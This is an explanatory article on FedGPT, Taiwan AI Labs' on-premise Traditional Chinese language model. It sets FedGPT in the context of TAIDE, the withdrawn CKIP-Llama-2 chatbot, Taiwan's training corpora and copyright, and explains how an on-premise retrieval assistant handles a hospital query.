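# FedGPT: Taiwan AI Labs' on-premise language model for Traditional Chinese

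## Why Taiwan wanted its own language models, 2017 to 2023

FedGPT is a generative AI platform that organisations run on their own machines. Its language model is tuned for Traditional Chinese, the written Chinese of Taiwan. Taiwan AI Labs, a non-profit research organisation, makes it with the company Yating Intelligence, which sells it to companies, hospitals, universities and public bodies.

Taiwan AI Labs says it was founded in 2017 in collaboration with Taiwan's science ministry, and calls itself the first non-profit AI research organisation in Asia. Its founder, Ethan Tu, worked at Microsoft for eleven years on AI in more than 44 languages and co-founded one of Taiwan's first public social media platforms, according to the Peruvian newspaper La Razón's *Taiwán fabrica el 100 % de los chips avanzados* (2026). The lab first worked on medicine, speech and smart cities. It also monitors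 disinformation on social platforms, and in 2024 published a report on online information operations around Taiwan's presidential election.

Taiwan AI Labs set up Yating in 2018 as one of several companies for particular markets. Yating (Yating Smart in the lab's English timeline) offered speech recognition for Taiwanese users and a transcription product. The lab now describes Yating Intelligence as a "strategic partner" focused on developing FedGPT, and Tamkang Times' *Taiwan AI Labs and TKU Launch FedGPT Certification Program* names Cheen Liao as the company's chairman. So the non-profit lab makes much of the public case for a product that a commercial company sells.

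Neither started out with large language models. Demand for a Taiwanese model came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when very little was available to meet it. *Extending the Pre-Training of BLOOM for Improved Support of Traditional Chinese* (March 2023), a paper on adapting a multilingual model, reported that no open-source model aimed at Traditional Chinese was publicly available.

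### How a model learns its Chinese

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a character or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Lecture slides from National Taiwan University present every stage of training as this same process with different data, each stage starting from the parameters the previous one produced. Pretraining uses almost any text, in enormous amounts, with around 15 trillion tokens for a recent model such as Meta's Llama 3. In fine-tuning, people supply examples of the answers they want. A further round may use people's ratings of the model's answers.

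Pretraining a model from scratch is expensive, so local developers usually take an existing base model and continue pretraining it on local text. Lin and Chen (2023) did this in *TAIWAN-LLM*, starting from Llama 2. They trained it to predict the next token in a corpus of 35.1 billion tokens from Taiwan, nearly half of them from social media and another 30% from news. Then they fine-tuned it on dialogues. Most of these came from existing instruction sets, with GPT-3.5 translating prompts and writing replies, but Lin and Chen wrote 947 conversations about Taiwanese matters themselves. Finally, they collected 20,000 pieces of user feedback and trained the model on the answers that users had liked.

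Continued pretraining contributed most to the models' knowledge of Taiwan. When Lin and Chen left it out, their larger model's accuracy on a test of Taiwanese knowledge fell from 70.9% to 56.3%. The feedback round barely changed the smaller model's average score. Training the larger model on another 9 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese web pages raised its score on Taiwanese knowledge but lowered its average over seven tests from 54.0% to 46.1%.

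A general model is trained on far less of this material. Tsai Tzong-han, who led the modelling group of the government-backed TAIDE project, said in an interview for Taiwan FactCheck Center's *台版ChatGPT「TAIDE」為何重要* that Simplified Chinese made up only 2% of ChatGPT's training data and Traditional Chinese almost none. OpenAI does not publish the composition of its data, so the precise figure should be treated with some caution. The imbalance between the two scripts is more plausible, because China has about sixty times Taiwan's population.

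The Chinese written in China and Taiwan differs in vocabulary as well as script. Software can replace most characters one for one, but this doesn't change the choice of words. A computer mouse is *shubiao* in China and *huashu* in Taiwan, and a pineapple is *boluo* in China and *fengli* in Taiwan. A model trained on text where *boluo* is far more common will tend to produce *boluo*, and converting its output to Traditional characters still leaves a Taiwanese reader with the mainland word.

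*Characterizing Bias* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers gave 11 models the definitions of 110 such items, 15 times each, and asked for the word. With prompts in Traditional Chinese, the average model used the mainland word at least three times in fifteen for 37.5 of the terms. With prompts in Simplified Chinese, it used the Taiwanese word that often for 4.4 terms. The mainland words appeared mainly for terms whose Taiwanese form is scarce even in Traditional Chinese text collections. The researchers used those collections as a substitute for the models' training data, which developers keep private. The evidence that scarcity explains the errors is therefore indirect, but the explanation fits the way the models learn. Most of the same models favoured Taiwanese names when asked to pick a job candidate from a list, so the errors do not show a general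 preference for the mainland.

Errors of fact have the same origin. When Lin and Chen asked ChatGPT where "NTU" is, it gave the address of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, but in Taiwan the letters mean National Taiwan University. It interpreted "22K" as the purity of gold, though a Taiwanese graduate would think of a notoriously low starting salary of NT$22,000 a month. When asked what a shop assistant means by offering a "carrier", it described shopping bags instead of the phone or other device that stores a customer's electronic receipt. The president of National Dong Hwa University, a FedGPT customer, made a similar complaint to reporters, saying that people who searched for the university on foreign platforms usually ended up at Donghua University in Shanghai (Taipei Times, 2025).

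Law is harder, because Taiwan has its own civil-law system with strong German and Japanese influences, and a plausible answer from another jurisdiction is wrong. In one exam question from Chen, Yeh and colleagues' *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a widowed father gives one son NT$1.5 million to study abroad and the other NT$1.5 million to open a shop, then dies leaving NT$3 million. Taiwan's Civil Code adds the business gift back into the estate but ignores the study gift, so the student inherits half of NT$4.5 million, or NT$2.25 million. All 13 models tested got this wrong, and 11 answered NT$1.5 million, as if the two gifts cancelled out. Three of the 13 had been trained for Traditional Chinese, which suggests that training on local text alone is not enough for a model to learn local law.

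Language models' gap in everyday knowledge about Taiwan has narrowed a great deal since 2023, when developers were reacting to much weaker systems. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats Taiwan's Chinese as its own linguistic and institutional context, including a separate calendar. The best model on its public leaderboard now correctly answers 91.6% of the benchmark's questions about daily life in Taiwan.

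### The CKIP-Llama-2-7b case

A chatbot from Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, turned a complaint about vocabulary into a national argument. The academy's Chinese Knowledge and Information Processing (CKIP) Lab has built Chinese dictionaries and text collections since 1986. In early October 2023, a researcher there put a trial model online, CKIP-Llama-2-7b, which was meant to improve the Traditional Chinese of Meta's Llama 2.

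People soon began asking the model simple questions. Radio Free Asia's *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line* (2023) collects the answers. In them, the model's nationality was Chinese and the national leader was Xi Jinping, although Taiwan's president was then Tsai Ing-wen. National Day was 1 October, China's date, instead of Taiwan's 10 October, and the national anthem was China's "The March of the Volunteers". The answers listed Fudan University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory as the model's creators. *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* (Ting and Chung, 2023) notes that users also reported getting answers about the constitution of the People's Republic of China when they asked about the Constitution. Academia Sinica took the model down on 9 October.

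According to Ting and Chung, the academy played the matter down. It said the model was the partial result of individual researchers' work, not an official product, and had nothing to do with TAIDE, which the National Science and Technology Council was then developing. The training text came mostly from Traditional Chinese Wikipedia, abstracts of Taiwanese theses and a collection called the Chinese Open Instruction Generalist. The researcher in charge added that the model was not designed for questions about anthems and national days, and that generative AI is prone to "hallucinations".

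Hallucination is a weak explanation, because the answers were correct for another country rather than invented. James Liao, the academy's president, gave a better one when he said that the researcher had saved time by converting Simplified Chinese data to Traditional characters. Global Voices identifies the converted data as the instruction collection and a second set, dolly-15K, and calls both mainland Chinese. That label is doubtful for dolly-15K, since the American company Databricks originally released Dolly in English, but a Chinese translation may well have come from the mainland.

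*China data slowing Taiwan's AI efforts* (Ou and Chin, 2023) reported a different explanation from Lee Yuh-jye, a research fellow at Academia Sinica, who blamed web content from China that had reached the bot through Llama 2. The base model could have introduced such content. According to Radio Free Asia, the chatbot drew partly on Atom-7b as well as Llama 2, and the Chinese Llama Community had made Atom by further pretraining Llama 2 on large amounts of Chinese text. The base model and the fine-tuning data probably both contributed. But the answer about Fudan and Shanghai points to the fine-tuning data, because a model is much more likely to learn another chatbot's self-description from dialogues with that chatbot than from general web text.

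Politicians of both main parties treated the episode as a security problem. Fan Yun of the ruling party spoke of "cognitive warfare", and Sean Liao of the opposition Kuomintang thought that Chinese data hidden in Taiwanese systems could be more dangerous than TikTok. Beijing's Global Times published *Taiwan 'self-developed' AI language model says 'the island belongs to China'* (2023) within a day of the withdrawal. An editorial in Taipei Times (2023) concluded, as many in Taiwan did, that the country needed a model built on data collected at home.

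The editorial conceded that this would be expensive. Usable text was also scarce, a problem money would not fix. Eric Huang, chairman of the Taiwan Artificial Intelligence Association, told Ou and Chin that Taiwanese developers either converted Chinese material or excluded it, and that excluding it could leave a model with too little training data and make it more prone to error. Lee complained that much of the text on Taiwan's own social media was gibberish, passing slang and quarrels. Better text was mostly under copyright, and the law professor Chang Kai-hsin pointed out that training requires too much text for anyone to ask every owner's permission. The state has since tried to help with an official training corpus. Academia Sinica's contribution, announced in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *MODA Partners with Academia Sinica to Release High-Quality Research Corpora*, contains a little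 over 6.2 million tokens, less than a five-thousandth of what Lin and Chen had used.

### The market in 2023

Many buyers worried less about where a model's training data came from than about where their own data would go. A bank that sends customer files to ChatGPT sends them to a foreign company's computers. Tsai said that public agencies could not use GPT for office work, because their data must not leak. At a forum held by the Taiwanese software firm Galaxy Software Services, its chairman, Perry Chang, called for a closed domestic model that would read Traditional Chinese, have knowledge of Taiwan's culture, keep data confidential and stay affordable, Taiwan News reported. The firm serves more than 2,000 clients, including financial firms, hospitals and government agencies.

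One Taiwanese commercial model was already on the market. On 17 May 2023, TWS, a cloud company backed by the computer maker ASUS, showed its Formosa Foundation Model, which has 176 billion parameters. In an announcement carried by TechPowerUp, ASUS described it as comparable to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT of the time, but gave no test results. TWS trained it on Taiwania 2, a supercomputer the government paid for under a four-year, NT$5 billion programme. Customers could adapt the model to their own field and move it between public and private clouds.

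Wu Han-chang, the general manager of TWS, said in a radio interview that organisations in finance, law and defence worried about privacy and wanted the model to run in Taiwan. He also argued that ChatGPT leaned towards English and Simplified Chinese, while his own model had a large amount of Traditional Chinese. 吳 and 張 wrote up the interview in *前瞻計畫4年50億催生全球前20大超級電腦「台灣杉二號」,建構台版ChatGPT*.

Wu and Chang were both selling something, as is Tu, who still warns companies that ChatGPT learns their customer data and business secrets and leaves them working for the AI for free. Their statements are good evidence of what vendors thought would sell, but poorer evidence of how many customers would pay for a weaker model to keep their data local. Wu's wording could also describe either a model in a Taiwanese data centre, which keeps data in the country, or a model on a hospital's own server, which keeps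 it in the building. FedGPT, which the lab launched in 2024 and whose name alludes to federated learning, offers the second, stricter arrangement.

### Three meanings of "trustworthy"

By the end of 2023, nearly everyone in this field was promising "trustworthy" AI, but the word was used to mean at least three different things. It appears in TAIDE's full name, Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, and throughout Taiwan AI Labs' publicity.

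A model is *locally accurate* if it uses Taiwan's words and gets Taiwan's facts, institutions and laws right. ChatGPT's mistakes with gold and shopping bags were failures of local accuracy, which anyone with a reference book can check for.

A model is *politically acceptable in Taiwan* if Taiwanese institutions can endorse its answers about the country's status and identity. This partly overlaps with accuracy, since naming Xi Jinping as Taiwan's leader is a factual error, but governments disagree on whether Taiwan is a country. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models in Chinese and English with ten prompts that covered both factual and disputed questions. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed every prompt in both languages, and all six Chinese models failed. Ko sits in Taiwan's legislature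 and did most of the scoring alone, so the results are best read as a measure of agreement with a Taiwanese position, which a Taiwanese ministry would still want to know. TAIDE's developers list "Taiwan values" among their training aims, alongside Taiwanese vocabulary and knowledge.

A model is *safe with private data* if the questions, documents and records that pass through it stay where their owner wants them. This depends on the machines the model runs on and the contract, and very little on what it was trained on. This sense is the closest to the goal of the Taiwan AI Federated Learning Alliance, which Taiwan AI Labs helped found in 2021 to advance AI while protecting privacy, according to AI Taiwan's *"Taiwan AI Federated Learning Alliance" encourages AI advancement while protecting privacy rights*.

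A system can meet one of these goals and fail another. Ko cites a test that used questions about pictures of Taiwanese daily life, in which Chinese models, especially Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, did better than Western ones. But every Chinese model in Ko's own test failed on sovereignty. A hospital that ran DeepSeek R1 on its own server would send no patient data abroad, but it would be using a model that scored zero out of ten on Ko's test in both languages. GPT-5.2 had a perfect score, but it runs on OpenAI's servers rather than the hospital's.

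## TAIDE, the government-backed open model, 2023 to 2026

Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which plans and funds public research, announced the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE) in February 2023, eight months before the trouble with Academia Sinica's chatbot. On 14 June it showed a trial model with 7 billion parameters. According to NSTC's *Industry, government and academia gathered to witness the release* (2023), university professors developed the model, the National Center for High-performance Computing (NCHC) supplied the computers, a sister centre for science policy collected the training text, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs was to judge whether the results were trustworthy.

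The council meant to supply a general model that ministries and companies would adapt for themselves. Its head, Wu Tsung-tsong, compared TAIDE to a car engine and left it to different fields to "make their own cars", according to Focus Taiwan's *Applications of Taiwan's new AI dialogue engine highlighted* (2024). In *Taiwan-developed generative AI system set to benefit all sectors* (2024), Jane Hsu, vice chair of the government-initiated Taiwan AI Center of Excellence, spoke of serving companies and financial institutions that will not give their data to foreign models. FedGPT's makers want the same customers. The ruling party also saw TAIDE as a strategic countermeasure to AI from China, Gi-Kuen Jacob Li writes in *Government Use of Copyrighted Works*.

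The Taipei Times put TAIDE's budget at NT$2 billion to NT$3 billion (US$65 million to US$98 million). That seems high for a project with six full-time engineers in its first phase, and it may include supercomputers shared with other projects.

### From Llama to TAIDE

The team built its trial model on Meta's original Llama and its first public model on Llama 2. The TAIDE model card, the technical description accompanying a release, explains how.

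The team first added 24,720 Chinese characters and common words to Llama 2's vocabulary, taken from the education ministry's character lists and more than five million sentences of Chinese text. Llama 2 has few Chinese characters in its original vocabulary and splits many of the others into several tokens. With the additions, a Chinese sentence takes fewer tokens, so the model runs faster and can handle longer documents. The team then removed duplicates, web code, phone numbers, email addresses, and gambling and pornographic content from the training text.

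The team then continued pretraining the model with one pass through about 140 gigabytes of text, including 41.44 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. This took 1,532 processor-hours on Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for such work at the time. The corpus had only slightly more Taiwanese text than Lin and Chen's, but the text came from very different sources. TAIDE's list includes civil court records, laws, the parliamentary gazette, thirty years of news from the state-funded Central News Agency (CNA), business and culture magazines, abstracts of publicly funded research, school curricula, dictionaries and twenty books of fairy tales. It has no social media, which was Lin and Chen's largest source. The team also included English text, mathematics and computer code, presumably to keep the model from losing those skills while it learned Chinese.

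The resulting model could continue a text but not reliably follow a request, so the team fine-tuned it on 128,000 pairs of prompts and answers. The fine-tuning emphasised five office tasks: writing articles, writing letters, summarising, translating from Chinese to English, and translating from English to Chinese.

"Taiwanese values" is one of the topics in the fine-tuning set, along with subjects like general knowledge and programming. The team has been vague about what it covers. TAIDE's 2024 slides have a heading on alignment with Taiwanese values but don't define them. At the 2023 presentation, Wu spoke more loosely of ethical guidelines and of output that matches the way most Taiwanese speak. In practice, alignment seems to mean training the model on sample answers that the team considers right for Taiwan. The team generated those answers with versions of Llama 2 it had trained, so an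 American base model also influenced them. Outsiders cannot easily check the result. TAIDE promised in the model card to publish the 128,000 pairs, but its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, offers only two small datasets, of 500 and 140 items.

### Asking for permission

Before training, the team asked Taiwan's Intellectual Property Office about copyright. The office holds that copying protected works to train a model requires the owner's permission unless the copying is fair use, and that the courts must decide what counts as fair use case by case. The team therefore approached owners one at a time.

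The Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates other officials, looked into this after the Academia Sinica affair and issued a scathing report (監察院, *調查報告*). TAIDE obtained 58 datasets from public bodies, only two of which were available in full on the government's open data platform. Four of 186 official websites had waived their rights clearly enough for anyone to copy the text. Some agencies could not give permission because outside contractors had written their pages and kept the copyright. The Ministry of Digital Affairs offered about 1,692 datasets in August 2023, but most government open data consists of statistics and lists, which are little use for teaching a model to write. TAIDE used none of these datasets, and the ministry didn't know this. CNA charged for its archive, while the private news site ETtoday provided its articles for free.

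The law scholar 章 (2025) concluded in *「主權AI」合法利用著作之精進可能* that the government must make good use of its own material before it can persuade private owners to contribute theirs.

Oscar Li, a member of the TAIDE team, says on his project page, *TAIDE*, that the project used only licensed data. This is fair for the Taiwanese material but harder to accept for the English text, which came from RedPajama, a collection drawn from web pages without asking each author. TAIDE's negotiations also could not cover the data Meta had already used to train Llama.

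### The releases

| Date | Model | Base model | Parameters | Terms or main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2024 | TAIDE-LX-7B | Llama 2 | 7 billion | Commercial use allowed |
| April 2024 | TAIDE-LX-13B | Llama 2 | 13 billion | Research only |
| 29 April 2024 | Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1 | Llama 3 | 8 billion | Preview, commercial use allowed |
| 11 February 2025 | Llama-3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Commercial use allowed; much longer documents |
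| 22 August 2025 | Gemma-3-TAIDE-12b-Chat | Google's Gemma 3 | 12 billion | Better at office tasks and conversation |
| 13 February 2026 | Gemma-3-TAIDE-12b-Chat-2602 | Gemma 3 | 12 billion | More training on Taiwanese text |

These models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, but with conditions. The 7-billion-parameter model has its own licence, the TAIDE L Models Community License Agreement, which ZoneTwelve reposted with a copy of the model in *TAIDE-LX-7B-Chat-GGUF*. Users must also follow Meta's terms for Llama and Google's terms for Gemma.

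TAIDE's small team had its own version of Llama 3 four days after Meta's model reached Taiwan on 19 April 2024, according to NCHC's *TAIDE has achieved success in one year* (2024). Training took 2,336 processor-hours, or about a day and a half if all 72 of the project's processors shared the work. The team could move this quickly because it had already collected the text and obtained permission to use it, which was the slow part.

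The team could not keep up that pace, and its next model took another ten months. In RTI's *Taiwan's version of ChatGPT "TAIDE" downloaded over 170,000 times* (2025), Yao Chin-min of NCHC said that Taiwan could not follow every new Llama. The centre also expected budget cuts to hurt the project. In 2024 the team had planned versions based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama and on Mixtral 8x22B, a larger model from the French company Mistral, but neither appears among its public releases. The newest version adds mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. According to the project's timeline, this improved the model's knowledge of Taiwanese history, geography and society and made its Chinese read less like a translation.

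### Who uses it

The 170,000 downloads by February 2025 are an uncertain guide to use, since a download may serve one student's experiment or a whole bank. Companies' use of the model is better evidence of demand. The Control Yuan found that 22 of the 60 software firms and start-ups to which the Ministry of Digital Affairs lent computing power in 2024 chose TAIDE as the model to fine-tune. Galaxy Software Services, whose chairman had called for a closed domestic model, built TAIDE into its products. Taiwan Business Bank used it to help staff find information about its frequently changing financial products. In June 2026, NCHC began offering computing power and workshops to companies that want to build on TAIDE, according to CNA's *國研院國網中心推AI賦能方案與工作坊 助創新應用推進* (2026).

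National Chung Hsing University built an agricultural search engine called Divine Farmer TAIDE, which answers technical questions and cites its sources. Fan Yao-chung, one of its developers, said it gave more detailed answers than an earlier system based on ChatGPT because its database included Ministry of Agriculture reports. This is weak evidence for TAIDE itself, since the university changed the model and the documents at the same time and Fan credited the documents.

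*Taiwan's experience getting a local-language AI past the classroom door* (Thian, 2026) gives the fullest account of TAIDE in daily use. It describes a chatbot that the National University of Tainan developed to teach Taiwanese (the local form of Hokkien) together with English. Lee Chang-shing's team first tried a translation model from Meta, but it struggled with Taiwanese expressions in the school materials. In the TAIDE version, the team's fine-tuned copy of Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, turns a pupil's speech into text, and TAIDE translates it. The pilot began at Rende Elementary School in Tainan in September 2024, with tablets used in lessons and clubs, and families could join in.

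The first obstacles were slow logins and some teachers' reluctance to use AI. Logging in threatened to take up lesson time, so the team replaced usernames and passwords with codes on scratch cards. In interviews, the reluctant teachers said they were afraid that their lack of skill would disrupt a class and that they would have more work. The team simplified the screens and visited the school to help, and the school gave teachers some pay for the extra time.

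The system also depended on NCHC, which provides the computing and stores the recordings of pupils' speech. When NCHC's service fails, the lesson stops until technicians fix it. Lee's team is now putting the models on computers that can work offline, so the school would no longer need a connection to a distant data centre. TAIDE's open weights make this possible. Privacy is a separate issue, because the team also uses the recordings to improve its speech recognition. It asks pupils and parents for consent, cuts the recordings into short anonymous clips and lets participants withdraw. Thian's account covers getting teachers and pupils to use the system, but does not establish how much Taiwanese the pupils learned.

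### The argument over size

TAIDE's convener, Lee Yuh-jye, said at the May 2024 presentation that Meta had trained Llama 3 on 24,000 graphics processors and "we only have 72". His answer was "to play smart". TAIDE's task was also much smaller, because it continued training an existing model on 43 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, while Meta trained its model from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens. TAIDE had about 1/330 of the processors and 1/350 of the text. Seventy-two processors were enough to adapt someone else's model but far too few to build a comparable base model, so TAIDE still depends on what Meta and Google choose to release.

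Some critics think this dependence limits how Taiwanese the model can be. Hou Yi-hsiu, then secretary-general of the foundation behind the Taiwan AI Academy, told the Control Yuan that adapting a foreign model was like teaching a foreign student, who would always keep an accent. In May 2023, the national audit office had already passed on complaints about too little money, computing power and data, and no clear business model. In its second phase, the project shrank from six full-time engineers to two, and from 32 part-time researchers to 22. In February 2025, Hou called its progress slow and said that AI development could not be funded one year and dropped the next.

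The team replies that it never set out to rival the largest models. Lee said so in May 2024, and Hsu said the purpose was "not to be the world's first or out-compete others". The council told the Control Yuan that TAIDE concentrates on its five office tasks and does not compete for the market. This is more modest than Wu's hope in June 2023 of an edge in AI for the Chinese-language market, but it reasonably describes what a small team can do.

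A hospital choosing software will compare TAIDE with everything else on offer, whatever its developers intended. The Control Yuan listed organisations that had already adopted leading commercial AI services, including the education ministry, the chipmaker TSMC and several hospitals. These services are ready to use and require no hardware maintenance, and customers seldom switch once they have adopted one. The investigators warned that TAIDE could end up like the many government phone apps that hardly anyone used.

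### More text and more computers

To help fix the shortage of usable text, the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) opened the Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus on 24 December 2025. Sovereign AI usually means a country's effort to control the data, models and computers its AI depends on. The corpus started with 600 million tokens in more than 2,000 datasets from some 200 agencies. According to MODA's *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online*, the ministry and the Intellectual Property Office wrote standard licensing terms for all the material, to spare developers the separate negotiations that had slowed TAIDE. By late January 2026 the corpus had 1.1 billion tokens, and about 20 organisations had applied to use it, Taipei Times reported.

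By December 2026 the corpus had reached 6.5 billion tokens, according to Yam News's (蕃新聞) *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026). More than half, about 3.5 billion tokens, is environment ministry material on subjects like water quality and climate. This material is useful, but it won't teach a model how people in Taiwan talk. The transcripts of Taiwanese-language television from a public broadcaster are closer to everyday speech, as are the roughly 20 million tokens on the Hakka language and culture that CNA's *數發部偕客委會新增客語語料 充實本土AI訓練基礎* (2026) reported in July. The whole corpus is still less than a sixth the size of the Traditional Chinese text used to train TAIDE's Llama 3 version.

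TAIDE and Google have both applied to use the corpus, according to MODA's *Government Supports AI Through Open Data*. Hou, now a deputy minister at MODA, wants other foreign developers to train on it too. That would help people in Taiwan who use foreign models, but weaken one of the reasons for building a local one.

Private funding for an open Traditional Chinese model arrived on 30 July 2026, when the TAIONE Open Source Foundation opened with NT$300 million for three years. Simon Lin, chairman of the electronics manufacturer Wistron, promised to support the model through the foundation so that Taiwan would not end up on the margins of the AI era, according to CNA's *推動成立台灣開源基金 緯創林憲銘：防AI時代邊緣化* (2026). *TAIONE foundation launches with NT$300 million* (Jing, 2026) reported that the money also has to pay for training engineers and helping companies adopt AI.

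Aaron Lee (2026), in *Wistron backs Taiwan's sovereign AI effort with 2.4 million computing hours*, calls the planned model Taiwan's first open-source language model. TAIDE's weights had been free to download for two years by then, so the label makes sense only if "open source" also requires public training data and code. Wistron's 2.4 million hours of computing are for 2026 alone. If these are hours on single processors, they total about a thousand times what TAIDE needed for its Llama 3 version, though start-ups and universities will get some of them.

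## FedGPT's design and launch, and what its privacy claim means, 2023 to 2024

FedGPT is a closed commercial product, and almost everything public about its design comes from Taiwan AI Labs, Yating or Ethan Tu. Anyone can download TAIDE, by contrast, and its model card lists the number of tokens used to train it. Taiwan AI Labs says that design work on FedGPT began in 2023 and that the model launched on 26 January 2024, eleven weeks before the first public TAIDE model. The exact day comes from a timeline that the lab compiled about two years later. An older version lists the launch under 2024 without a day.

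The government had just encouraged such products. On 3 October 2023 the cabinet issued a guide to using generative AI, DIGITIMES reported. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, said the cabinet's guideline for the public sector strongly favoured "edge AI", which runs on an organisation's own machines. Tang expected this to increase spending on hardware, because each internal network would need its own computing power.

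### What is public about the model

FedGPT combines a language model with speech recognition, retrieval from the customer's documents and a vision-language model, which interprets images, according to 潘 (2026) in *雅婷智慧推全地端AI平台 「FedGPT」獲2027年台灣精品獎*. 趙士翔 (2025), who covered the lab's January 2025 conference for the news site 波新聞, reports that one tool turns internal documents into a knowledge base and another trains a model for a particular task.

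趙 reports that FedGPT Pro, the professional edition, has 34 billion parameters. Seven weeks earlier, Taiwan AI Labs had ranked FedGPT Pro among models with 14 billion, so the name probably covers more than one size. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 34-billion-parameter model takes up 68 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200 processor has 141 gigabytes, which is consistent with the lab's statement that the standard version of its 2025 edition, AgentTeam, runs on a single H200. To run a model of this size, a hospital would need a proper server but not a data centre.

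The lab has not named the base model. It says the 2025 models went through "domain-adaptive pretraining", another term for continued pretraining, so they started from an existing model. The lab also reports using 4,600 hours on H100 processors to train on more than 100 billion tokens, which is far too little computing time to build a competitive model from scratch. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so an H100 running at 40% of its top speed could train a model of about 11 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in that time. A model with 34 billion parameters would need more than 4,600 hours even at full speed, unless the lab used lower-precision arithmetic or trained only some of the parameters.

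趙's article describes FedGPT as technology built in Taiwan. That may be fair for the later training and the software, but it doesn't establish whose text the base model was trained on. A Taiwanese ministry would have good reason to ask about that text after the trouble with CKIP-Llama-2-7b.

The lab's figures for its training data are also difficult to reconcile:

| Date of statement | Tokens | Description |
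|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | More than 15 billion | Biomedical text |
| January 2025 | More than 100 billion | Traditional Chinese text |
| January 2025 | 100 billion | Text supplied by the Taiwan AI Federated Learning Alliance |
| April 2025 | "Trillions" | Traditional Chinese and English text |
| 2025, for AgentTeam | More than 100 billion | Professional data specific to Taiwan |
| 2026, for the 2024 launch | More than 600 billion | "Traditional Chinese large language model" |

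These figures probably count different things. The 100 billion may be the Taiwanese text that the lab added to its base model, while "trillions" makes sense only if it includes the text the base model's developer had already used. If the 600 billion were all Traditional Chinese, it would be about fourteen times what TAIDE used for its Llama 3 version and more than ninety times the government's whole training corpus. It more likely includes English or refers to a later version, but the lab has not explained the figure.

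Tu told reporters that FedGPT emphasises verified sources and Traditional Chinese texts from Taiwan, and that the alliance had certified the model as trustworthy, according to Taipei Times. The lab has not published a list of those sources or explained what permission it has to use them, so outsiders cannot check the data, whereas they can check at least part of TAIDE's. The certificate is also weak evidence, because Tu was the alliance's president when it started in 2021, according to AI Taiwan.

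Price and licence terms are also private. In August 2026 Yating agreed with BestCom, a distributor in the Synnex group, to sell a standard package of tested hardware and software, according to CNA's *雅婷智慧與群環簽署MOU 推最懂台灣的標準化地端AI* (2026). Three weeks later, Yam News noted that the companies had not announced the package's server, models, price or first customers.

### One question through an on-premise system

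The privacy claim is easier to judge than the model itself, because how such systems handle documents is well understood. For example, a nurse might ask a hospital's assistant how long an opened insulin pen can be kept in the ward's drawer, and the answer is on page 14 of the hospital's drug manual.

The system has to index the hospital's documents before anyone can ask questions about them. Software extracts the text, including text in scanned pages, and cuts it into passages of perhaps a few hundred characters. A small embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system stores the vector with the passage, its page number and a record of who may read it.

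When the nurse types the question, the system checks the nurse's login and turns the question into a vector *q* in the same way. It compares *q* with the vector *p* of every passage the nurse may read, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| × |*p*|)

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (0.6, 0.8) and the insulin passage is (0.8, 0.6), their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, since both vectors have length 1. A passage about parking, with vector (0.8, −0.6), scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Many systems also use an ordinary keyword search, which is better at finding exact drug names and form numbers.

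The system then writes a prompt containing the question, the best few passages and an instruction to answer only from them. The language model generates an answer from this prompt, and the nurse sees it with a link to page 14. The exchange doesn't change the model's parameters, and no record of it remains unless the software saves a log.

Cloud products use the same method. Microsoft's *Formosa GPT*, a brochure for a Taiwanese company chatbot, shows document extraction, a vector database, a permission check and links to sources. The language model is OpenAI's and runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so the question and the passages travel to Microsoft's computers over a private connection, whereas in an on-premise system they stay on the hospital's network.

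### What staying on-premise protects

Running everything locally removes one large risk, because no outside AI provider receives the question and passages, so none can keep them, train on them, lose them in a breach or hand them to a foreign court. Tu's warning that companies end up working for the AI for free is too broad, since OpenAI says it does not train on business customers' data by default. But a hospital with its own server does not have to trust that promise, as an OpenAI customer does. Tu also argues in La Razón that a company that holds its own data can change models without giving anything up. Retrieval makes this practical because the documents are stored outside the model, so a new model can use them too.

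On-premise deployment does not protect a hospital's records from its own staff, who are a more common threat than a foreign provider. If someone has saved a payroll file in a folder that all staff can open, few people will find it by browsing, but an assistant with the same access will find it for anyone who asks about salaries. The permission check can't prevent this because it relies on the permissions the hospital has set.

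Answers can also be wrong. The index may still contain last year's manual, the search may return a passage about unopened pens, or the model may misread the right passage. The nurse can catch such mistakes by opening the link to page 14.

Fine-tuning makes private text harder to remove. A hospital can delete a document from a retrieval store and rebuild the index, and the assistant can no longer quote it. But if the hospital has fine-tuned the model on patient notes, some of that text may remain in the parameters, especially text that appeared many times, and a user with the right prompt may be able to extract it word for word. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered names and phone numbers from OpenAI's GPT-2 this way in 2020. FedGPT offers both retrieval and fine-tuning, and its publicity tends to call both training. Taipei Times reported that National Dong Hwa University's assistant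 was "trained on more than 5,000 documents", but Taiwan AI Labs describes the same documents as a knowledge base, which suggests retrieval.

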